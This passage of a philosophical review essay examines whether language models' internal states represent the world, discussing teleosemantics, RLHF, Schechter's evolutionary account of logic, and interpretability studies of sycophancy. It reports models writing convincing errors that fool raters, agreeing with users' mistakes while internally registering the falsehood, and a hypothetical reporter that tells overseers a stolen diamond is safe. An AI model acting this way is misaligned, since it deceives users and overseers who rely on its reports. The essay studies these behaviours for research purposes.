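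They also consider how a system might acquire such functions without any change to its weights. For example, a prompt might give several colour names with their numerical codes and ask for the code for cyan. The examples set a standard that the answer can meet or fail to meet, and that standard depends on what cyan looks like. Any function acquired this way would disappear when the conversation ended.

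In a blog post about the published paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière add, more tentatively, that training on prediction alone may sometimes be enough. Their example is board-game models like Othello-GPT, which predict better if they track the position on the board. The toad example suggested the same reply to Hofweber and colleagues' argument.

They disagree more sharply with Hofweber and colleagues about cameras. A model that receives images could learn only patterns in pixels, just as a text model might learn only patterns in words. On their account, a camera helps only if training selects the model's states for what they indicate about the scene.

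### Can a small amount of training make the difference?

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, agrees that pretraining doesn't give a model functions directed at the world. Suppose someone invented an elaborate artificial language in which no expression referred to anything. A model trained on a large body of text in this language would probably predict it very well, so predicting text well doesn't require any connection with things outside the text.

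This shows that a model could predict well without representing a world. It doesn't show that a model of English succeeds in the same way, since English text varies with things like the weather and the results of matches, and the invented text doesn't.

Grindrod also doubts that fine-tuning could turn states that are about nothing into states that are about the world. Pretraining accounts for most of what makes language models impressive. Even without fine-tuning, GPT-3 beat earlier models that had been fine-tuned for particular tasks. Grindrod finds it odd that such a marginal procedure should determine whether a model's states are about the world.

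The oddness may come from expecting function to depend on the amount of training. Pretraining might build a state that carries information about wells, and brief fine-tuning might then strengthen the state's influence on answers because the information makes the answers true. This small change to the weights would change why the state has its influence. Fine-tuning has also become more central to what models can do since Grindrod wrote, as Coelho Mollo and Millière note. Still, his objection has some force against the claim that fine-tuning gives all of a model's states a new function. If raters never ask about Bolivian rivers, it is unclear why a state that helps predict text about them should have acquired a new function.

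Grindrod's own proposal is to look at the words instead of the internal states. According to Millikan, a word or grammatical form gets its function from its own history, in which people keep using it because it serves both speakers and hearers. Declarative sentences function to give hearers beliefs, and they do this by corresponding to possible states of affairs. A model that has learnt when and why people use these sentences continues their history, so the sentences it produces have their ordinary meanings.

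If Grindrod is right, a model's statement that the sunspot cycle lasts eleven years is true because of what the words mean in English and how the Sun behaves, whatever is going on inside the model. The dispute about internal states is then about whether anything inside the model is *supposed* to match the facts, not about whether or how often models' answers are true.

### When the capital moves

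Williams describes a case in which the two standards give different results. Suppose Poland officially moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków. The news hasn't spread, nobody has retrained the model, and it still completes "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw". The model has failed if its task is to name capitals, but it has succeeded if its task is to give the most likely next word, because most people would still write "Warsaw".

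Williams decides which task the model has by looking at what *stabilised* its dispositions, meaning the feedback that created or reinforced them. In pretraining, this feedback depended on how probable the words were, whether or not they were true. In RLHF, raters reject some answers for being false, which makes similar answers less likely. Williams thinks that a model trained with RLHF can have the task of giving true answers, because the falsity of the rejected answers is part of what caused its present dispositions.

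A model whose overall task is prediction could still have parts that represent the world. If it is asked to continue an essay written by someone who is bad at geography, it might first work out the real capital and then shift its answer towards the mistake such a writer would make. It might also go straight from the essay's words to the likely mistake, without representing any capitals. Either process could produce the same answer, so Williams proposes a test of the model's internals.

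He begins with an experiment by Merullo and colleagues, who found a single vector (a fixed list of numbers) that they could add to a model's activations to turn a country into its capital, such as "China" into "Beijing" or "Somalia" into "Mogadishu". Adding it had no effect in 37% of cases. Where it worked, the model was apparently using a relation that holds between many countries and their capitals, but the experiment doesn't show whether that relation is between places or between words that often occur together.

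For some countries, the capital is not the city that appears most often near the country's name in text. People probably write "Sydney" near "Australia" more often than "Canberra", for example. A researcher could adjust the model's activations to fit the real capitals more closely, then adjust them to fit the word statistics more closely, and compare the effects on the model's success. Success would mean more probable text for a pretrained model and more true answers for a model fine-tuned for truthfulness.

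In the nearest existing experiment, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that pushing activations away from a city's true latitude and longitude made two models much worse at naming the city's country. But both models had only been pretrained, so on Williams's account the researchers should have measured how probable the answers were rather than whether they were true. They also didn't try the rival adjustment towards word statistics. No one yet knows whether any model passes the full test.

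### The argument that fine-tuning points to human beliefs

A 2026 paper, *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, accepts the teleosemantic approach but concludes that current models have serious trouble meeting the condition about selection history. It argues that the states of a pretrained model represent statistics about which expressions appear together. Fine-tuning redirects those states, but towards human beliefs, as expressed in text and in people's annotations of the model's outputs.

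One way to argue for this is to hold the training data fixed and vary the facts. Two planets could have the same books, websites and ratings, but clean village wells on one and contaminated wells on the other. Nobody has detected the contamination, and it has left no trace in any text. If developers on both planets follow the same procedure with the same random numbers, they will produce identical models, even though the wells differ.

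Toads on the two planets could see the same small dark shapes, even if the shapes were flies on one planet and bits of ash on the other. The toads on the second planet would starve. Selection depends on what the shapes are as well as how they look, because the toad has to eat what it catches. RLHF has no equivalent of eating, so a false answer that looks true to the rater earns the same reward as a true one. Wen and colleagues found this when their models learnt to write convincing errors.

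This is a serious problem for the claim that RLHF selects against false answers because they are false, since it does so only when the rater notices that they are. Hofweber and colleagues anticipate the problem and allow that feedback from raters might connect a model's states only to what the raters believe. They observe that a camera raises a similar worry, because it shows how things look, and that philosophers have long had the same worry about human perception. But people, like toads, suffer the consequences when things aren't as they look.

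The uranium example addresses Coelho Mollo and Millière's first condition by explaining how information about uranium can reach someone through other people's words. It doesn't remove the problem, because the challenge concerns their second condition, which is about what the history of selection favoured.

The challenge is weaker where the reward doesn't come from anyone's opinion, as when RLVR rewards code for passing its tests. Coelho Mollo and Millière also mention recent robot models, in which training selects some states because they help choose actions that change the world in the intended way. If a robot's reward depended on whether a cup was actually on the shelf, a false belief about the cup could lower that reward, much as the ash harms the toad.

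*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* also argues that a system can be competent about the world, at least in the sense of understanding it, without having states directed at the world. So its conclusion about content isn't a claim that models are unreliable. In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant reaches a similar view by asking what scientific models represent. He argues that a language model represents a class of appropriate language that its makers have constructed, rather than representing the world directly.

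### A fact-checker with mistaken labels

Suppose a company trains a model to mark claims as true or false. Its staff label 10,000 claims, and 9,700 of the labels are right. The other 300 are wrong because they concern bats, which all the labellers believe are blind. After training, the model has an internal state that is active when it marks a claim true and inactive when it marks one false. When the model is given the claim "Bats can see", the state stays inactive and the model marks the claim false.

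None of the works above discusses this case, but their principles give different verdicts on it.

| View | What the state is supposed to match | Is it wrong about bats? |
|---|---|---|
| Hofweber and colleagues | The truth, if labels can connect a state to more than the labellers' beliefs | Yes, with that proviso |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | The facts, because the labels were meant to record them | Yes |
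| Grindrod | Possibly nothing outside language | The printed answer is false, whatever the state is about |
| Williams | The facts, if training rejected answers for being false | Yes, with that proviso |
| *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* | The labellers' beliefs | No |

The labellers' verdicts explain all 10,000 results, while the truth explains 9,700. By the reasoning that Williams applied to the frog, the state should be about the verdicts. A defender of the truth reading might treat the 300 bad labels as noise, since the toad's ancestors sometimes swallowed dirt and the toad's state is still about flies. But swallowing dirt never helped a toad, whereas denying that bats can see did help the model, because training made the true answer less likely every time the model gave it.

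A better argument for truth takes in more of the history. The company hired these labellers because it expected them to be right, and if a zoologist pointed out the mistake, it would relabel the claims and train the model again. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that developers' design choices are arguably a form of selection too. If the company regularly discards models that make false judgements, then truth has helped to determine which model is in use. But this depends on what the company does. If its customers also think bats are blind and nobody complains, the wider selection favours the same error as the labels.

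The answer seems to depend on whether anything besides the labels would have counted against the mistake. If the labels were the only influence, the toad comparison supports the view that the model's internal state is about the labellers' verdict. If the developers also check the model against measurements or experts and act on what they find, there is a case for saying that the state is about the truth.

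The example also assumes that a single state determines the model's answers. A model pretrained on plenty of zoology might instead have one state that separates true claims about bats from false ones, and a later step that reverses the answer to match the labels. These parts would have different functions. We can't use a theory of content to determine whether training has produced this kind of model or one with a single state.

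### Having a function and performing it well

The fact-checker's answers about bats are wrong even if its internal state has the function of indicating truth. Teleosemantics was designed to allow for such errors, which would be impossible if states always performed their functions.

A state can keep its function even if it fails most of the time. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that prey animals often react to predators that aren't there, because a false alarm harms them far less than a missed predator. Suppose a fox causes one rustle in fifty, running away reduces a rabbit's fitness by 1 unit, and staying put when there is a fox reduces it by 1,000. Over fifty rustles, a rabbit that always runs loses 50 units and one that never runs loses 1,000. Selection favours the rabbit that always runs, though its alarm is false 49 times out of 50. The alarm still has the function of indicating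 foxes, because it was selected for making rabbits run when a fox was there.

Training could have similar results. A model might have the function of answering truthfully and still do badly because its training was short, its questions are unlike those in training, or the facts have changed. If Poland moved its capital, a model that is supposed to name capitals would still answer "Warsaw", so it would fail the variance condition for truth-tracking without losing its function.

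Reliability doesn't require the function of tracking truth either. Suppose a fact-checker's state is only supposed to match the labellers' verdicts. If the labellers are wrong about 3% of claims, as the approval-tracker's raters were about questions, the fact-checker can still be right about 97% of claims like those in its training set.

A function implies some past success, since an effect that never occurred couldn't have helped to preserve anything. The toad's ancestors must have caught some flies, and a model trained for truth must have received some of its rewards for true answers. But success can be rare, as with the rabbit's alarm, which succeeds only one time in fifty.

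## How much of a model's reliability can selection explain?

Selection gave the rabbit's alarm a function without making it accurate, so a history of rewards doesn't automatically explain why a model's answers are mostly true. The most fully developed explanation of reliability by selection is Schechter's argument that natural selection could have made people reliable about logic. Most of the objections he answers also apply to trained models, where some are stronger and others weaker.

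People usually come to believe logical truths by reasoning, so he thinks the real task is to explain why their rules of inference are reliable. It isn't obvious how such rules could have helped anyone survive, because the conclusion of a valid argument contains no information that its premises lack. He answers that the rules turn information into a form that people can act on. Someone who wants a glass of water may believe that there is one in the kitchen or the office, and that there isn't one in the kitchen, but she won't walk to the office until she concludes that there is one there. He suggests that this ability was especially useful in long-term planning, where our ancestors had time to think and mistakes could have serious consequences. He presents this as a sketch of a possible explanation, and leaves the question of what actually happened to empirical research.

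Deduction is more clearly useful to a language model. A logic puzzle may contain everything needed to work out its answer, but a checker rewards the model only when it states that answer.

### Difficulties that carry over from evolution

The philosopher Stephen Stich doubts that evolution favours truth as such. Evolution doesn't always produce the fittest mechanism, which in any case isn't always the most accurate one. A quick method that takes little effort can beat a more accurate one, and false alarms can be worth tolerating, as they were for the rabbit. Schechter accepts these points but thinks they matter less for deduction. Our deductive rules are so simple that a less reliable version would be no easier to use. We also use the same rules for every subject, so nothing consistently favours one kind of error over another.

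Training with an accurate checker avoids much of Stich's problem because it rewards correct answers. The problem remains when models are trained on ratings, since a persuasive wrong answer can be rated as highly as a right one. The claim that nothing favours one kind of error can also be badly wrong for models. Bottman and Oblomkov's logic puzzles were pure deduction, yet under some rewards the models classified every underivable goal as derivable.

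Selection must also explain how far our reliability extends. Natural selection presumably favoured ancestors who reasoned well about food, danger, shelter and mates, using fairly simple thoughts, in the actual world. Yet our rules of inference also work for algebraic geometry and the geology of Mars, for thoughts of any complexity, and in every possible situation. Schechter explains this wider reliability as a by-product. Selection favoured rules that were accurate in a limited range of cases and took little memory and effort to store and use, and the simplest rules of that kind happen to work everywhere. He adds that a by-product explanation is satisfying only if the by-product is closely related to what selection favoured. If reliable rules were a by-product of selection for large ears, for example, our reliability would still look like an accident.

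The range of subjects is less of a problem for language models than for people. Schechter's examples of topics on which evolution didn't select for good reasoning include how best to make a cheese soufflé. Training text contains plenty about soufflés, as well as about Mars and algebraic geometry. But this breadth weakens the by-product explanation. Someone whose ancestors reasoned only about food and danger can reason about Mars only by using rules that work more generally. A model trained on text about Mars might have picked up separate habits for that subject. Good answers on many subjects are therefore weaker evidence of a general rule in a model than in a person.

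Complexity seems to be harder for models. Every training set has a longest problem, and selection on short arguments can leave flaws that only longer ones expose. Suppose that a model applies a rule correctly 99% of the time and that a single slip ruins the answer. It will solve about 90% of ten-step problems but only 37% of hundred-step problems. If training raises its accuracy at each step to 99.9%, it will solve 99% of the short problems and 90% of the long ones. The same improvement adds 9 points on the short problems and 54 on the long ones, so training on long problems selects much more strongly for accuracy at each step. Schechter attributes most of people's logical mistakes to slips in applying reliable rules. It is less clear that a language model has perfectly reliable rules that it sometimes misapplies.

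Selection can explain more about models' reliability in hypothetical situations than about ours. Our ancestors survived or died only in the real world, but training text includes novels, thought experiments and exercises about imaginary shops. Each of Bottman and Oblomkov's puzzles also stipulates its own facts. A rule of inference that worked only with true premises would fail on many of these. No training set covers every possible situation, so the by-product explanation is still needed, but it has less left to explain.

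### Why the blue dice show sixes

These difficulties are about whether selection could produce reliable reasoning at all. Schechter uses dice to illustrate a further question, about exactly which fact selection would explain. Suppose someone rolls 77,760 sets of five fair dice, each set a different colour, keeps the sets that come up all sixes and throws the rest away. Each set has a 1 in 7,776 chance of coming up all sixes, so she can expect to keep about ten. Her selection explains why every set she has left shows sixes, but not why a particular one of them, say the faded blue set, does, because those dice would have landed the same way if she had kept everything.

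The philosopher Elliott Sober holds that natural selection has the same limit. If a school admits only children who read at a certain level to a classroom, its policy explains why everyone in the room can read that well, but not why Sam, who is in the room, can. Similarly, selection can explain why most people have opposable thumbs, but to explain why a particular person has them, we need to look at what she inherited and how she developed.

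Karen Neander objects that Sober treats selection as a single sieve, when natural selection works over many generations. Suppose the woman makes many copies of the sets with the most sixes, rerolls one die in each copy, and then repeats this. All sixes will soon be a common result, because earlier rounds have filled her table with sets that already have three or four sixes. So selection has helped create the sets with five sixes. Schechter agrees that earlier selection can explain why a new trait appears in a population, but he doesn't see how it explains why one individual has the trait. Birch (2012), in *The negative view of natural selection*, argues that the case for Sober's limit relies on a flawed test of what counts as relevant to an explanation. Birch points out that if that case were sound, what selection can explain would depend, surprisingly, on the metaphysical question of whether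 an organism could have had different origins.

Schechter thinks that an account of human reliability mainly needs to explain the population's reliability. If a few of countless random reasoners happened to be reliable, that wouldn't be very surprising, just as it isn't surprising that some particular person wins a lottery. He is less sure what to say to someone who wonders why she herself is reliable. A person who depends on one language model for medical questions is in a similar position. She wants to know about that model, and learning that unreliable models tend to disappear may not reassure her much.

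### Choosing a model and changing one

Some of the selection that developers use only filters a model's answers. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem one time in five. It makes eight attempts, and a perfect checker passes on a correct one if there is one. With this kind of best-of-*N* selection, the user gets a right answer about 83% of the time. The checker explains why the answers that reach the user are mostly right, but not why the model got any of them right. The model still succeeds only one time in five, so if the developer removes the checker, the user's success rate falls back to 20%.

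Choosing among finished models is a sieve too. It explains why the model on sale did well on the developer's tests, but not how that particular model came to do well. It can also select for luck instead of ability. Suppose twenty models would each get 70% of all questions right in the long run, and a developer gives each a separate test of 100 questions. The best score will typically be about 78, but the winning model will still average only 70% on new questions. Selection can deliver a reliable model only if at least one of the candidates is already reliable.

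Gradient descent is more like taking the blue set, leaving any sixes on the table and rerolling the rest until all five dice show sixes, which takes about 13 rolls on average. This procedure explains why the blue set shows sixes, because without it the same dice would almost certainly show something else. In training, one network goes through many small changes, and with different rewards the same network would have given different answers. Sober's limit applies to selection that sorts individuals whose traits are already fixed. A network exists before it is reliable and becomes reliable through these changes, so selection can help explain why that particular network is reliable.

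Selection by reward can't be the whole explanation, though. GRPO can only strengthen right answers that the model already sometimes gives, and the reward doesn't explain where those came from. They come largely from pretraining, much as new traits in biology come from mutation and recombination. Some of the model's reliability is therefore explained by an earlier round of selection, which favored accurate prediction.

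### How far training resembles natural selection

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) describe training as a kind of artificial selection in which configurations of weights persist if they reduce the model's error. They note a crucial difference from biological evolution, which is that mutations are random, while training changes the weights in whatever direction lowers the error. They don't think this difference affects their question, which is whether training can give functions to a model's internal states.

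A random mutation arises independently of fitness, the standard that later preserves it, so selection can only sort the variants that mutation supplies. Gradient descent calculates each change from the model's error, so the standard helps produce the improvement as well as keep it. The standard therefore plays a larger part in explaining a model's reliability than fitness plays in explaining a single mutation.

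*The Darwinian Mind of the Machine* (Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro, 2026) argues that "learning" is the wrong word for training, and that language models are better seen as products of very fast evolution in an environment made of text. This may be a good way to understand how models come to handle grammar, but learning is the closer comparison for the question about individuals. A pupil whose teacher corrects her sums is the same pupil afterwards, and the corrections help to explain why *she* now gets them right.

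Other comparisons with evolution are about whole products, not weights. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich start from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring inherit the differences. A single network in training doesn't meet these conditions, because there is no population. Successive generations of AI products might, but so do domesticated animals such as dogs. Boudry and Friederich think domestication is the better model for AI products, because people control which systems get developed and released. This kind of selection favours accurate models only if developers or their customers care about accuracy and can recognise it.

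Boudry and Friederich, who are mainly concerned with whether AI systems will evolve to be selfish, also point out that engineers have some understanding of what a change will do before they make it. Suppose an engineer adds chemistry textbooks to the training text because she expects them to improve the model's chemistry, and they do. Her company then tests the model and releases it. The test explains why the company kept the change, but her knowledge of chemistry textbooks explains why there was a good change to keep. Developers also borrow improvements from one another, so some of a product's reliability can come from methods that none of its predecessors used. The more foresight and borrowing contribute to reliability, the less of it is left for selection among products to explain.

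### Right answers, or answers that happen to be right

A complete account of how a model came to give its answers could still fail to explain why they are true. The philosopher Hartry Field raises this problem for evolution. Natural selection might have favoured people who accepted the correct logic, whichever logic that is, or people who accepted one particular logic that happens to be correct. In the second case, we would know why people reason as they do, but it would still look like a coincidence that they are right.

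Dan Baras thinks that no further explanation is needed when the beliefs are necessary truths. He holds that we explain our reliability if we describe starting conditions that made it very probable. Necessary truths have a probability of 1, so we only need to show that we were very likely to hold the beliefs we do. Schechter replies that information can make something probable without explaining it. Someone who has looked at many snowflakes can be confident that all snowflakes have six-fold symmetry without knowing why.

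Those observations aren't starting conditions, as Schechter admits, but a training run provides an example closer to what Baras requires. If a developer repeats the run with the same data, code and random numbers, on a computer that performs every step identically, she will certainly get a model that gives the same sums. She could know this without knowing why the sums are right. To understand why, she would also need to know, for example, that a checker had rejected the wrong ones.

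Field argues that we can't tell his two possibilities apart with a test that works well for hearts, because nobody can apply it to logic. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, and both traits spread because animals with hearts left more descendants. Silent hearts that pumped blood would still have spread, but noisy hearts that didn't pump blood would not have. Selection was therefore *for* pumping blood, and the noise was a by-product. To apply this test to logic, we would have to imagine a world where a radically different logic was correct and work out which creatures would survive there, and we don't know how to do that.

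Schechter thinks this objection would undermine every causal explanation. One contrived trait, for example, is having a heart that pumps blood while classical logic is correct. We can't imagine a creature having a heart that pumps blood without having this trait, at least not in a way Field would accept, but hearts still spread because they pump blood. Schechter also suggests that our ancestors needed only a logic that was roughly correct, powerful enough to be useful and simple enough to use. If they could have ended up with any of several such logics, the features those logics share explain more than the details of the one they got.

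Networks trained on the same kind of problem provide a small-scale example of these alternative histories. Goldstein and Levinstein describe research on modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, where 9 + 5 is 2. Some networks learnt to place the numbers on a circle and add them there, while others learnt a different algorithm. This suggests that training favoured getting the sums right, by whatever method a network happened to find.

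For facts that could have been otherwise, a developer can deliberately reward false answers. Suppose she trains a model with an answer key that wrongly gives the length of the sunspot cycle as nine years. Training will then strengthen the answer "nine", regardless of the cycle's actual length. So this kind of training selects for answers that match the key, and those answers are mostly true because the key is mostly right. She could do something similar with inference. If a faulty proof checker accepted "If it rained, the road is wet; the road is wet; so it rained", training on its verdicts would presumably teach a model to reason that way.

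Truth can still be part of the explanation, because a correct answer key records what astronomers found. Schechter (2010), in *The Reliability Challenge and the Epistemology of Logic*, lists the ways beliefs might come to match the facts: the beliefs might depend on the facts, the facts might depend on the beliefs, both might depend on something else, or any consistent set of beliefs about the subject might be correct. A model's answer about sunspots depends on the facts, but only through a chain of people.

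That chain is harder to complete for logic. A proof checker has sound rules because its programmers reasoned well about logic and noticed when early versions went wrong. If we ask why the programmers were reliable, we return to the question Schechter tried to answer with evolution. Training can spread this reliability to new systems, and may even produce systems that make fewer slips than the programmers. But an explanation that starts with a sound checker assumes that somebody was already reliable about logic.

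### Questions that training never checked

So far the explanation covers only questions like those scored in training. When people ask about things nobody has checked, selection can explain a model's reliability only through whatever general rule the model has learnt. Schechter argues that for deduction this rule is likely to be a good one. To make an inference rule that resembles one of ours but sometimes fails, we would have to add a condition such as "except when the premises are about Mars". The exception complicates the rule without any benefit, so selection for accurate and simple rules would tend to remove it.

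The networks that learnt modular addition fit this argument. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, they first memorised particular examples and only later switched to a general method. A list of memorised sums is about as far from a simple rule as possible, and the networks replaced it even though it worked well on the training examples.

But the simplest rule that fits the training questions need not be about the truth. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security cameras will show. To find out what is really happening in the vault, its developers train a *reporter* that answers questions using the system's internal state. They can train it only on cases where people know the answer. A reporter could do perfectly in these cases as a *direct translator*, which puts into words what the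 internal state indicates about the vault. It could do equally well as a *human simulator*, which works out what a person watching the video would believe. If a thief steals the diamond and leaves a convincing picture of it in front of the camera, the translator reports the theft, but the simulator answers that the diamond is safe.

Training might produce the simulator because it is simpler. A translator has to connect the system's own representation of the vault with human concepts such as "diamond", and this may become more complicated as the system becomes more capable and less like a person. A simulator needs a model of how people draw conclusions from video, which needn't become more complicated. Christiano and colleagues considered penalising slow computation, since a simulator has to go through a person's reasoning while a translator can use what the system has already worked out.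 However, they couldn't rule out cases where translation takes longer. They were looking for ways training could go wrong, so their argument shows that training could produce a simulator, but not that it usually would.

This is compatible with Schechter's claim about exceptions. The rule "Say what a person would believe" has no exceptions, but it matches the truth only when people are right.

The fact-checker whose labellers thought bats were blind can illustrate how such rules compete. Suppose the labellers also believe that goldfish forget everything within seconds, but that none of the 10,000 training claims mentions goldfish. Here is how three possible rules would do:

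| Rule | Training labels matched | "Bats can see" | "Goldfish can remember for months" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the truth | 9,700 | True | True |
| Report the truth, except about bats' sight | 10,000 | False | True |
| Report what the labellers believe | 10,000 | False | False |

Training discourages simply reporting the truth. The other two rules match every label, so the model may learn whichever is simpler. A single exception for bats probably adds little complexity. But if the labellers were wrong about dozens of unrelated subjects, a rule of reporting the truth would need dozens of exceptions, while one rule about the labellers' beliefs might cover all of them. The preference for rules without exceptions that Schechter relies on would then favour the labellers' beliefs over the truth.

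Correcting the labels about bats would stop training from favouring the false answer. Reporting the truth would then fit every label, but so would reporting the beliefs of the labellers who made the corrections. The developers could find out which rule the model had learnt by asking it about goldfish, as long as they knew more about goldfish than the labellers did.

A pretrained language model doesn't have to build either rule from nothing. Training it to predict text rewards it for tracking what people believe, and often what is true as well. Later training might only have to connect one of these to its answers. The complexity of that connection could be quite different from that of a translator or simulator built from scratch, so the original comparison of simplicity may not settle which of them training produces.

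Bottman and Oblomkov's 2026 experiments suggest that training can also select a much cruder rule. Their collapsed models habitually answered "derivable", which required neither working out the truth nor simulating a person. A program gave the rewards, so the experiments don't compare translators with simulators, but they do show that a preference for one verdict can generalise.

Schechter's argument from simplicity is strongest for logic, the subject he designed it for. To predict how a person would judge a long proof, a model needs both the rules of inference and an account of where her attention would lapse, so it is simpler just to apply the rules. In the vault example, predicting the person's belief may be simpler than tracking the diamond. She believes the diamond is there because she sees it on the screen, while a system that tracks the real diamond also has to account for thieves,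 cameras and pictures.

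## Do systems trained for approval still register what is true?

Suppose a model agrees with a student that sunspots increase every hundred years. Its internal state may still mark the claim as false. In that case approval training explains the model's answer, but something else, most likely pretraining, explains what it has learnt about the Sun. A developer might then be able to read the truth from the model's activations, or use a little more training to bring its answers into line with what it has learnt. But approval training might also have changed the internal state, so that nothing in the model marks the claim as false. Then the developer would have no correct information to recover, and the mistake would affect other tasks that need the same information, even when no one's approval is at stake.

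Some evidence already favours the milder possibility. The sales assistant in Liang and colleagues' simulated shop did better on a quiz than with customers, and Bottman and Oblomkov's probe could still distinguish derivable puzzles from underivable ones after their models had stopped doing so. But the quiz only shows how the assistant answers in a different setting, and Bottman and Oblomkov used a program to reward their models rather than anyone's approval.

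Better feedback can't guarantee that a model reports what it has registered. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. As in the vault example, correct feedback can't distinguish a translator from a simulator. The theorem doesn't show how often training produces each, but it gives researchers a reason to look inside the model.

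### Reading activations and changing them

As a model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token. To train a truth probe, researchers run hundreds of labelled statements through the model and record these activations, often at the last token of each statement. A linear probe then computes

> score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*w* · *h* + *b*)))

where *h* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights and *b* is a constant. Fitting the probe means choosing *w* and *b* so that true statements score near 1 and false ones near 0. The weights pick out a direction in the space of possible activations, and moving along that direction raises the score. The probe receives only the activations, never the words.

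Researchers test the probe on new statements, preferably about other subjects. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. It is 1 for a perfect probe, 0.5 for one that does no better than chance, and 0 for one that ranks every pair backwards.

Researchers test whether a model uses what a probe reads by changing the activations and observing the output. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, scales the probe's direction so that adding it to the average false statement's activations gives them the same probe score as the average true statement's. The researchers add the direction while the model is labelling a false statement, then measure how much more likely the model is to answer "TRUE". Suppose the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE" averages −0.8 for false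 statements and +0.8 for true ones. If adding the direction raises the average for false statements to +0.4, it has closed 1.2 of the 1.6 gap, an effect of 0.75. Researchers can also remove a direction, by subtracting the part of the activations that lies along it, or disable a whole component of the model.

### Components shared by sycophancy and lying

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, used these methods to test whether sycophantic models fail to detect a user's mistake or detect it and agree anyway. The study covered twelve open-weight models from five companies, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights. It focused on attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

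Pandey ranked the attention heads in each model twice. One ranking measured how much a head's output differed between prompts where the user suggested a wrong answer to a trivia question and prompts where the user suggested the right one. The other measured the difference between false and true statements about other facts, with no user opinion included. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, the two top-15 lists shared 13 heads, where chance would give about one. Across the twelve models, the overlap between the top heads in each ranking ranged from 40% to 87%, with a median of 67%. When Pandey replaced the true-or-false comparison in Gemma with a task that didn't involve judging correctness, the overlap fell to 5 of 15.

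Silencing the shared heads in Gemma raised its sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging statements went from 69% to 70%. The heads therefore help the model avoid agreeing with a user's mistake. Since its accuracy did not fall, the information it uses to detect falsehood must also be available elsewhere in the model, and the heads seem to matter mainly for applying that information to what the user has said.

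It is harder to show that the signal is present when the model agrees with a user who is wrong. Pandey's ranking compares prompts by whether the user was wrong, not by whether the model then agreed. Gemma normally agreed only 28% of the time, so the average difference could come mostly from prompts where it did not agree.

Pandey also compared models before and after further training:

| Training | Sycophancy | Internal measure |
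|---|---|---|
| Meta's update of Llama-3.1-70B to Llama-3.3-70B | 39% → 3.5% | Shared heads in the top 72: 57 → 51 |
| Mistral-7B to Zephyr-7B, by direct preference optimization | Rose by a factor of 3.6 | Correlation between the two rankings: 0.846 → 0.848 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, trained against sycophancy | 28% → 2% | AUROC changed by less than 0.026 |
| Gemma-2-2B, trained against sycophancy | 52% → 28% | AUROC changed by less than 0.026 |

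The AUROC in the last two rows measures how well a probe transfers between detecting a user's mistake and detecting a false statement. Pandey decided beforehand to treat changes of up to 0.05 as equivalent to no change. The training used 1,000 pairs of trivia answers, and similar training on neutral pairs changed the AUROC by less than 0.002.

The two Llama versions started from the same pretrained weights. Removing the sycophancy direction raised agreement by 10.5 percentage points in the older version and by 27 points in the newer one, from 3.5% to about 30%. So the newer model's resistance seems to depend on a signal that the older model also had but acted on less. Pandey found a similar overlap in a Qwen model that had only been pretrained, which suggests that the signal comes from pretraining.

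In three of the four rows, however, training made the models *less* sycophantic, with little change in these internal measures. Only Zephyr became more sycophantic, so it comes closest to testing whether training that encourages agreement leaves the signal intact. Its result also suggests that the signal survives, but the correlation between the two rankings shows only that the two tasks still rely on similar heads. It doesn't show whether those heads still distinguish true claims from false ones as accurately as before.

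### Giving in on facts and on opinions

The signal might also have little to do with truth. A model can give in to a user's political opinion without saying anything false, and if its activations then look the same as when it gives in on a fact, a sycophancy probe may only be detecting giving in. Pandey found that agreeing with opinions involves many of the same heads, but that they write in a direction nearly unrelated to the one for factual correctness. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. It was between 0.43 and 0.81 for the directions for factual sycophancy and false statements, and below 0.14 in absolute value for those for opinions and factual correctness.

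In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) found that whether a system trained for approval still registers what is true depends on the model. In the conversations they studied, the assistant first corrects a false claim or stays neutral about an opinion, and then the user pushes back. For each of these two kinds, they collected 500 replies in which the model gave in and 500 in which it didn't. They then tested whether a probe trained on one kind of sycophancy could detect the other.

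| Probe trained on | Probe tested on | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Facts | Opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinions | Facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Opinions | Opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |

Opinion and factual sycophancy look much alike in Gemma, where the directions that increase them have a cosine of 0.84, but not in Llama, where the cosine is −0.11. Consistent with this, changing Llama's activations along the opinion direction moved its rate of opinion sycophancy over a range of 59 points, while changing them along the factual direction moved it over only 19. Adjusting the two directions separately cut opinion sycophancy to 7%, compared with 14% for a single combined direction.

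So a probe that detects sycophancy in Gemma may be detecting something general, like the act of backing down, rather than a record that the user's claim is false. Baez and colleagues also took the activations at the end of the conversation, when the model's reply already showed whether it had given in, so a probe could succeed by picking that up. Their experiments are good evidence about how models represent sycophancy, but much weaker evidence about whether a model that gives in has registered the truth.

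### Evidence that training moves the record

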